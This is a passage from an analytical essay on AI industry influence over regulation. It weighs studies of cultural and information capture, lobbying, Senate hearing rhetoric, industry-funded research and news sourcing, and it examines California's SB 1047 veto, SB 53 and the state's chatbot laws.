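Officials may favour an industry without expecting anything in return. In another chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture and used it to explain why American regulators were so lenient with banks before the crash of 2008. Many regulators identified with bankers, knew them socially and looked up to them.

With AI, deference to people of higher status seems to matter most. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, seven of which raised the influence of status. One European interviewee thought that elected officials echo executives because the officials like to be near "the cool tech CEO". A researcher described executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and who claim that the people who build AI are not afraid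 of it because they understand it. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry the way Kwak thought bank regulators identified with banks.

This deference looks much like Postman's knowledge monopoly, but it isn't necessarily regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss require intent and action by the industry, and a senator who has admired engineers since childhood may defer to them without any encouragement from Google. A technopoly could therefore produce the same weak laws as a captured legislature without meeting their standard. To blame the companies, a critic would have to show that they cultivated the admiration and that it changed a decision.

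### What researchers have seen the industry do

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviews most often identified these channels of influence:

- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all (15 of 17)
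- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13)
- academic capture, in which companies steer research through money, jobs and access to computers (10)
- information management, mainly the withholding of facts that officials need (9)
- cultural capture through status, and influence over the media (7 each)

A former congressional staffer said companies can set the agenda in a meeting by arguing about technical details, which they like to do. The staffer compared a legislator who joins in to a civilian disputing strategy with generals, who have all the statistics and can always produce more. The civilian loses the argument without ever asking whether the war is a good idea.

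The counts don't reliably measure how important each mechanism is. The researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts, spoke to nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. Seventeen interviews can establish that people close to the process have seen agenda-setting, but not that it is twice as important as a mechanism that eight people mentioned. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. They also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness.

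Stigler described firms that use regulation to shut out rivals, but most of the interviewees worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of them, an economist, doubted that regulation would add much to the barrier to entry when training a model could already cost a billion dollars.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Reuters had published 75 of the articles around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The team found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. Nearly half of the 100 articles contained some justification for treating the industry leniently, most often that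 regulation stifles innovation.

The total of 249 depends heavily on what the team counted. Their list includes lobbying and bribery, but also "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws. A company that trains a model on pirated books may well have broken the law, but that doesn't mean it has captured a regulator, and a court may yet hold it liable. The list also includes governments that adopt the industry's framing, but a minister who says that red tape holds back growth may have believed it for thirty years rather than taken the view from the industry.

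The choice of articles matters as much. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves (about ten of 25) and in 3% of those from Reuters (about two of 75). Reuters may neglect lobbying, or people who study capture may save articles about it, and probably both are true. Whatever the reason, the percentages don't measure how much lobbying goes on.

Two members of the team coded each article separately before comparing results. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, as is normal, and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, they dropped one coder's label of economic coercion of the government for a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up. Even so, if two trained readers using the same codebook disagree this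 often, capture is not obvious from a news story.

Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and cannot show whether any of the mechanisms affected regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat corporate influence as an emergency. It may be one, but their counts don't establish that. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

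### Burying the regulator in paper

In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described a different danger, "information capture", which can happen without anyone lying or paying a bribe. Before an American federal agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and has to consider them. A court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. Companies therefore have good reason to submit everything they can think of, and the agency cannot safely disregard any of it. Groups with few lawyers and engineers fall behind and eventually drop out, leaving the agency to negotiate with those who can still follow the discussion.

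This is a more exact version of Postman's complaint about too much information, and researchers can look for it in the comments that agencies publish. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, which left 2,664, and used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited.

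In comments of equal length, businesses cited more sources than individuals but fewer than every other group, which suggests that they were not overwhelming agencies with evidence. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

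Tran and colleagues reasonably conclude that comments alone offer little support for information capture, but their test doesn't fit Wagner's theory well. She complained about the quantity of material, which a comparison at equal length leaves out. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. A long technical argument can also occupy an agency's staff for weeks without citing anything. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may be leaving the harder work to the associations that represent them.

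Civil society is not always independent of business either. The economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied American rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 and found that after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. Tran and colleagues interpret the wide range of sources in civil society comments as a sign of "honest brokers", who keep many options open for officials. But Tran and colleagues did not record what the comments argued for, and a comment can cite many sources in favour of a single option.

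Much of the important discussion happens before the comment period begins. Wagner and two colleagues later examined federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency published its drafts, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups had. Tran and colleagues had no record of such contacts for AI, and they could not measure whether the comments changed anything. Other research on whether comments change rules is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues have found that agencies respond to comments, particularly those from business. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. He thinks agencies often mention comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

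For AI, too little information looks like a bigger problem than too much. The flooding of officials with material came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while companies managing what officials can find out came up in nine. One interviewee gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. An agency can hire more people to read long submissions, but that won't help it learn what a company has chosen to leave out.

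### Does lobbying change the outcome?

None of these studies was designed to measure whether the industry got its way, and no count of meetings or comments could show that. Companies hire more lobbyists when a bill threatens them, so heavy lobbying can go along with frequent defeat. Lobbying can also succeed without appearing in any newspaper or public docket, as when a chief executive persuades a committee chair over dinner not to write a bill.

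Some researchers have found ways around the problem. In 2012, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average, though the lobbyist knew as much about policy as before. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection, but the study doesn't show whether it got them better laws.

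In 2016, the economist Karam Kang estimated what companies gained by lobbying Congress on energy. Lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of becoming law, yet the average return was over 130%. This can happen when the stakes are high. Suppose a bill would cost a company $1 billion, and $2 million of lobbying lowers the bill's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The company saves $5 million on average, but the lobbying changes the outcome of only one such bill in 200. If further spending has even less effect, this would also help explain Tullock's puzzle about small lobbying budgets.

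The broadest study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They picked Washington lobbyists at random, asked what each had been working on most recently, and followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of them. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the side with less, while defending the existing policy was a much bigger advantage.

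Baumgartner and colleagues note that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, many of which the wealthy won. Wealthy interests may therefore have shaped policy years before researchers began measuring the effect of their money. AI companies have had little time to accumulate such victories, but they benefit from the status quo because no specific federal law covers most questions of AI safety.

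A bill in Congress has to get through committees and both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then past the president. Opponents can stop it at any of these stages, so companies that want no federal AI law would win most of the time with modest lobbying, and quite often with none. Because most bills fail, the failure of an AI bill is weak evidence of capture. It is still a failure of oversight by the first of the four tests, whoever is to blame.

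The same advantage belongs to the companies' opponents when the companies want something new. The companies need Congress to override state AI laws, which the Senate refused to do in 2025. A clear exemption from copyright law would also need new legislation, and record companies and authors would be defending the existing law. If Baumgartner and colleagues are right, the industry should be better at blocking safety bills than at getting state laws overridden or winning a copyright exemption. A well-funded industry that could dictate policy would do about equally well at all three.

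AI differs from most of the 98 issues in how much changes while Congress does nothing. Farms go on much as before when Congress leaves farm subsidies alone, but AI companies release more capable systems every few months, so the absence of AI law affects more and more of what people do. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "drift" for rules that stay the same while their effects change. Opponents of AI law gain ground with every year of deadlock without having to win a vote.

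## Who shapes how lawmakers and the public understand AI?

A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits greatly if legislators already believe that no sensible regulation is possible. Its lobbyists can argue this, but most people get their ideas about AI from other sources, such as testimony at hearings, newspaper forecasts, funded research and comparisons they hear and repeat. People who are trusted in these settings have cultural authority, a source of discursive power that works without lobbying. If Postman was right about knowledge monopolies, this authority is likely to belong to the people who can build AI, even on questions that aren't about building it.

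### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony from the 21 witnesses. She sorted passages by theme to find beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her own list only partly supports this. She labels eight of the 21 simply as industry, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Five more have a partial or former industry label, but they include some of the industry's best-known critics. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking companies to pause training their most powerful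 systems, and William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI over its approach to safety. The other eight were four academics, three people from media companies and their trade associations, and New Hampshire's secretary of state, and no trade union or consumer group testified.

The subcommittee's choice of witnesses is mixed evidence for Postman's claim that people grant technical experts authority outside their competence. For the hearing on journalism, it invited the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, two media trade associations and a journalism professor, and nobody from an AI company. For the hearing on faked videos in elections, it invited the New Hampshire official and the heads of three technology start-ups.

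Leach found that three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance American values by building it. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caution. Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". At the same hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach objects that he gave no evidence for this figure, which she calculates is 222 times the value of the American stock market. Russell had reached a similar figure in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* by supposing that AI could give everyone on earth a comfortable Western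 income. He, too, had signed the letter asking for a pause, so people can believe AI will bring huge benefits without opposing regulation.

Witnesses and senators ruled out several kinds of regulation in passing:

- **A pause in development.** Blumenthal said "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around.
- **Limits on the technology's spread.** Dally said that the genie was already out of the bottle.
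- **Rules for the technology itself.** Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" that would cover only particular uses of AI, so as not to hinder innovation.
- **Close state control.** Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up Deep Media, contrasted America's market-driven tradition with Europe's concern for rights and China's reliance on the state, and warned Congress against copying Chinese rules.

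Leach's quotations don't establish her claim that senators adopted these ideas from the industry's witnesses. Senator Cory Booker used the image of the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally used it at the third, in September. Senator Chris Coons expressed concern about Chinese AI at the first hearing, almost a year before Gupta testified. The senators may have absorbed these ideas from companies earlier, or everyone may have been repeating common ideas.

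Blumenthal was also less fatalistic than he appears in her paper. In September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law that would make developers of advanced models register with an independent licensing body. Congress did not pass such a law, but the two men evidently thought legislation could regulate AI development.

There is better evidence that companies shaped the debate on privacy. Leach builds on the work of the law professor Ari Waldman, who looked at more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. At every one, executives described privacy as users' control over their own data. That definition lets a company collect almost anything as long as it offers a settings page. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance often adopted the industry's own practices as ways to meet the agency's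 standards.

### From the counterculture to the manifesto

In 1964, students protesting at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they felt the authorities were treating them as data. Americans later came to associate computers with freedom. Fred Turner, in his 2006 history *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, explains this change largely through Stewart Brand and his friends. In 1968 Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* for young people who were leaving the cities to live in communes. It offered deerskin jackets alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators. Many of its readers had given up on politics and hoped that good tools and a changed consciousness would transform society instead.

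In 1985, Brand started the WELL, an early online forum, and in 1993 members of his circle helped create the magazine *Wired*. As journalists, they reported on communities they had built themselves, so they became the obvious people to ask about the internet. By the mid-1990s, Congress and company boards were welcoming them as guides to a "New Economy". Many argued that in this economy, government should deregulate the technology industry and let it lead.

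Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, called this outlook a "bizarre fusion" of San Francisco's bohemians with Silicon Valley's businesses. Its believers expected the internet both to replace corporations with a community of equals and to create a perfect free market, and they never had to choose between the two. In response, Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the American government had paid for nearly all of the internet's first 20 years, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, accused them of "a profound ignorance of economics". Barbrook and Cameron were right about the subsidies, but bad regulation might still harm an industry that developed with public money.

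Barbrook and Cameron thought business had taken over the radicals' work, but Turner argues that this wing of the counterculture had embraced technology and enterprise from early on. If he is right, no company planned Silicon Valley's authority, so it would not count as capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) directly links Brand to the present AI debate. It lists Brand and Rossetto among the movement's "patron saints", along with Kevin Kelly, who was executive editor of *Wired*. Andreessen holds that technology is the only perpetual source of growth and that more technology can solve any material problem. He describes a campaign against technology and life that has used names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He argues that AI could prevent many deaths, so slowing it down would be "a form of murder".

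Andreessen says his philosophy is material, not political, and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer must be right about politics, at least, since the manifesto names socialism, central planning and bureaucracy as enemies.

Andreessen's firm is "the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican aides considering moves that might affect the industry's AI plans, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, a hostile 2026 essay. Officials and aides may call because of his arguments, but he also spent $5.5 million in 2024 to help elect Donald Trump.

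### How typical is the manifesto?

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) measured how far the industry's leaders share what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. From a list of 19 leading executives and investors, he chose the seven who had written most substantially about AI and society: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He selected two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

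He labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, counted them per 1,000 words and gave double weight to the more central or forceful kinds. Each text received a score for the doctrine and a score against it. "Adherence" is the first score minus the second, and "balance" is the smaller score divided by the sum of both. A text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, while a completely one-sided text has a balance of zero.

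The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were nearly as one-sided in the other direction. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of a near-perfect future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Every text except the manifesto acknowledged risks, but then resolved or excused them in ways that favoured technology.

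Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai, for example, wrote in 2020 that good regulation would consider safety, fairness and accountability, and in 2025 that policy should address risks "without stymying innovation". But each author's trend is based on only two texts, and, as Pérez-Urbina recognises, a writer may have adapted to a new audience.

A more serious problem is that the scoring gives a technical remedy for a risk double points for the doctrine, so a carmaker who responded to road deaths by proposing seat belts would appear to be a strong believer in it. A rebuttal of a criticism also counts towards the doctrine, even if the criticism was wrong. The scores therefore describe how executives write about technology but cannot show whether their trust in it is excessive. Pérez-Urbina also does not claim that these texts changed anyone's mind. His most useful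 finding is that the industry's leaders disagree, because a legislator who wants to defer to them still has to decide which of them to believe.

### Three arguments against regulation

The claim that AI is inevitable has some basis in fact. As Dally told the Senate, researchers have published the algorithms, and anyone can send software across the world "at the press of a button". No government can erase the knowledge of how to train a model. Many companies are competing, so one that stops will mostly lose its customers to the others. None of the leading companies paused, as Blumenthal had predicted.

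But a senator who predicts that a pause won't happen helps to make that outcome more likely. Comparing AI to a genie also confuses whether a technology exists with how fast it develops, who owns it and how it is used. Training a leading model takes data centres that are hard to hide and billions of dollars' worth of chips, most of them made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Governments can control both, and the export controls on Anthropic showed that they can restrict the models too.

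Leach points out that the industry's witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that regulation might stall it. Both could be true if strict rules in one country merely moved the work to another. In that case, the argument against regulation is about foreign competition, and claiming that AI is inevitable doesn't strengthen it.

The second argument, that regulation stifles innovation, is well supported in some cases. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that after the EU's data protection law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half. Rules that cost every firm the same amount hurt small firms most, as Altman warned the Senate. Andreessen's accusation of murder is absurd, but if a rule delays a good treatment by a year, some patients who would have lived will die.

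Rules can also push companies to invent things. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90%. They protested that they could not do it in time and won some delay, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. People can argue that any rule hinders innovation, so the argument is little help in judging a particular one. Publishing a required safety plan costs very little compared with a $100 billion construction budget, and a legislature can exempt small firms.

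Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, and concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. But other people may also bear much of the harm, and a company that does not pay for that harm has too little reason to prevent it.

Montgomery's narrower proposal, to regulate only uses, makes sense for a model that writes poems in one office and screens job applicants in another. It works less well when the danger comes from the model's abilities. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can do so for anyone who gets hold of it, whatever use its developer intended.

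The argument about China deserves the most weight. AI has military uses, and a dictatorship with the best systems could do a lot of harm. China is a serious competitor, as DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in early 2025. If only the United States stopped, it would lose at least part of its lead, and Andreessen is right that democracies need technological strength to defend themselves.

China, however, regulates AI heavily, as Gupta implied when he cited its rules as the ones to avoid. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. DeepSeek built its model under that regime, so a country can evidently regulate AI and stay competitive.

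Companies also appeal to the rivalry selectively. Nvidia's Dally urged senators to preserve America's lead, but the company later lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips to China. Cooperation is possible too, since the American and Chinese governments both signed a declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The rivalry is a good reason not to halt the most advanced work in one country alone, but it doesn't justify leaving election fakes or automated hiring unregulated.

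### Who pays for AI research

Companies can also influence what legislators know by funding AI researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%.

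The true share is probably higher. Researchers often leave funding out of their acknowledgements, and those who work for Google do not normally list Google as a funder. The data also exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Company-funded papers also have more influence than their number suggests, since 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Other researchers may cite them because they are good, since companies have the computing power and can afford to hire skilled researchers.

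None of this is strong evidence of bias, since company funding for a paper on faster image recognition is unlikely to mislead lawmakers. Industry ties matter more in research on AI's harms. Gnewuch and Ruas report an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies, though a tie doesn't show that an author changed a conclusion.

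Research on social media comes closer to showing an effect. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the work in top journals had industry ties that should have been disclosed, and that most authors had not disclosed them. Researchers with such ties were less likely to study the effects of platform-wide features, which regulators would most want to understand. Companies may steer their partners away from awkward subjects, or they may choose partners who were never interested in them. Either way, officials who read the journals learn less about those features. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends that anyone who summarises research for policymakers give more weight to fully independent work.

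Companies have more direct control over their own staff. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the harms of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper still came out, and publicity from the dispute helped make it one of the best-known criticisms of the technology.

### Who appears in the news

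Journalists rely heavily on industry sources when they cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* described a similar pattern in a 2018 study, before ChatGPT existed. A third of British articles on AI were based on industry sources, nearly twice as many as were based on academic ones. Journalists also rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem.

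But a reporter can quote an executive to contradict them. During the months covered by the American sample, the New York Times was suing OpenAI for using its articles to train models. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) judged the tone of coverage by using language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 articles on AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The lessons in North American articles were more often about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and less often about progress and cooperation.

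About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at about 41%. When Piper and Pearman accounted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to five.

The two kinds of count are compatible because industry sources can decide which products and predictions make the news even when reporters take a sceptical tone. The quotation figures are therefore better evidence that the industry sets the agenda than that its coverage is favourable.

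### Limits of the industry's authority

The researchers who criticise this authority have commitments too. Pérez-Urbina calls himself a "concerned techno-optimist", compares the doctrine to a contagious disease and presents his paper as an intervention against it. Leach set out to find beliefs that reflected the industry's view of the public interest, and takes it as settled that AI systems copy human knowledge and never learn. She also agrees with the linguist Emily Bender that AI will never live up to the companies' promises.

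That view has held up poorly. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AI would one day help people make new discoveries, and it now does. The companies have often been right about what AI systems would be able to do when their academic critics were wrong, so a senator who listened to Altman on that subject was not deferring blindly. Their record is weaker on whether such abilities will cure cancer or make everyone prosperous, because that also depends on hospitals, employers and tax law, about which AI engineers have no special knowledge.

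Critics of the industry can also reach large audiences. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a hostile history of OpenAI, became a bestseller in 2025. So did *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI. The investor Peter Thiel thought Yudkowsky important enough to name him, in a lecture that autumn, as the kind of person the Antichrist would be.

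In June 2026 A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, told an international meeting of news executives that technology companies were stealing their work and undermining democracy. The Nation (2026) noted that the publishers there had a commercial interest in agreeing with him, and expressed surprise at how little they covered the speech.

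## How have AI bills fared in California?

In November 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates persuaded California's voters to exempt them from a labour law. The law, which the legislature had passed a year earlier, would have made most of their drivers employees with a right to overtime and sick pay. The companies wrote a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to keep the drivers as contractors. They spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, mostly trade unions. Uber and Lyft also threatened to suspend their services in the state. About 59% of voters approved the measure. Many of them may have liked cheap rides, but they heard far more from the companies than from the opponents. Most amendments to the measure require a seven-eighths majority in the legislature, which makes it very hard for legislators to change.

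AI companies have even more at stake in California. The state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its laws also tend to spread. Carmakers adopted its exhaust standards well beyond the state, and its 2018 privacy law prompted other states to write their own. New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

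But California also depends on the technology industry for tax revenue. Personal income tax is the state's largest source of revenue, the richest 1% of taxpayers usually pay 40% or more of it, and their incomes rise and fall with technology shares. A governor has reason to worry about driving these people away even without any lobbying.

### SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. No model on the market was known to have passed that threshold at the time, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

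Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and have a way to shut it down. The developer could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

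OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should set such rules. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill informed", and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Supporters included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, and Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer.

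Anthropic took neither side at first. In July 2024 it sent legislators a list of requested changes, and in August a state Assembly committee adopted several. Legislators dropped a proposed agency for frontier models. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and both houses approved the final one comfortably.

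Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that the bill might protect people "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits them, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a model was used in risky settings.

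### Was the veto a case of capture?

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires an accuser to provide evidence on the public interest, the shift in policy and its cause. Newsom's veto clearly moved policy towards what most of the large companies wanted, and their letters show that they were trying to bring it about. The votes in both houses are decent evidence of what Californians' representatives thought the public interest was, but Newsom was also elected by Californians.

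Nobody has proved that the companies' efforts caused the veto. Newsom also had tax revenue to protect, senior members of his party to please and a possible presidential campaign to consider, and he may well have believed his argument about innovation. His objection that the bill covered only the largest models was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a law with the same limit.

The August amendments are better evidence of the industry's influence than the veto, because Anthropic publicly asked for specific changes and legislators made them. It is much less clear that those changes hurt the public. Removing the power to sue early weakened the bill, but the amendments also answered some reasonable objections and may have helped it pass. There is a stronger case that the veto hurt the public, but the evidence that the industry caused it is weak.

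### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on it. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The table compares SB 53 with the final version of SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500m a year |
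| Safety plan | Developer must write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Kept |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on serious risks |
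| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1m per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million, which is less than Meta spends on construction every five minutes.

Critics conclude that industry pressure removed the binding provisions from California's AI safety law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. A July 2025 draft would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees protected as whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California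 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

Supporters see SB 53 as a workable law that passed despite opposition from much of the industry. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce, and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, so the attorney general can now enforce promises that used to be public relations.

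The critics and supporters of SB 53 are both mostly right. After the veto of the stronger bill, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all, and Californians are better off with the law than without it. If this was capture, it was a weak form. The legislature had just lost a stronger bill, so it had good reason to write a milder one without being told to, which weakens the critics' case. The supporters' case is weakened by how little the law can require, since a company can comply by writing a modest plan and following it.

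### Chatbots, children and the ballot

Newsom made a similar compromise on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. In October 2025 he signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to keep sexually explicit material from them. Families can sue a company that breaks the law. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, had withdrawn its support because it thought late amendments made the bill too weak.

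On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which the group had sponsored. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating, among other things. Technology trade associations had campaigned against it. Newsom wrote that the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using such tools. He had a point, since no developer could then guarantee what a chatbot would say, but that could equally be a reason for children to wait until developers can.

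Common Sense Media responded by proposing a ballot measure, as the ride companies had done in 2020, but this time to impose rules. OpenAI proposed a rival measure. In January 2026 the two agreed on a single measure, and OpenAI promised $10 million to support it. Some other children's advocates thought the compromise was too lenient on OpenAI. California lets sponsors withdraw a measure before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can also file one to bargain with legislators. A property developer used this tactic to get the state's 2018 privacy law passed. In September 2026 Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology, including new restrictions on chatbots.

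In 2025, Meta created a super PAC to back candidates in California elections, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and gave it $20 million. It also joined Google in setting up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC to support candidates for the state legislature, according to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. The two PACs' combined $30 million equals $300,000 for each of the 100 legislative seats up for election in 2026. Jenkins reports that most of the ads AI-funded groups have run across the country do not make AI an issue, so voters may not learn from an ad what its sponsor wants.

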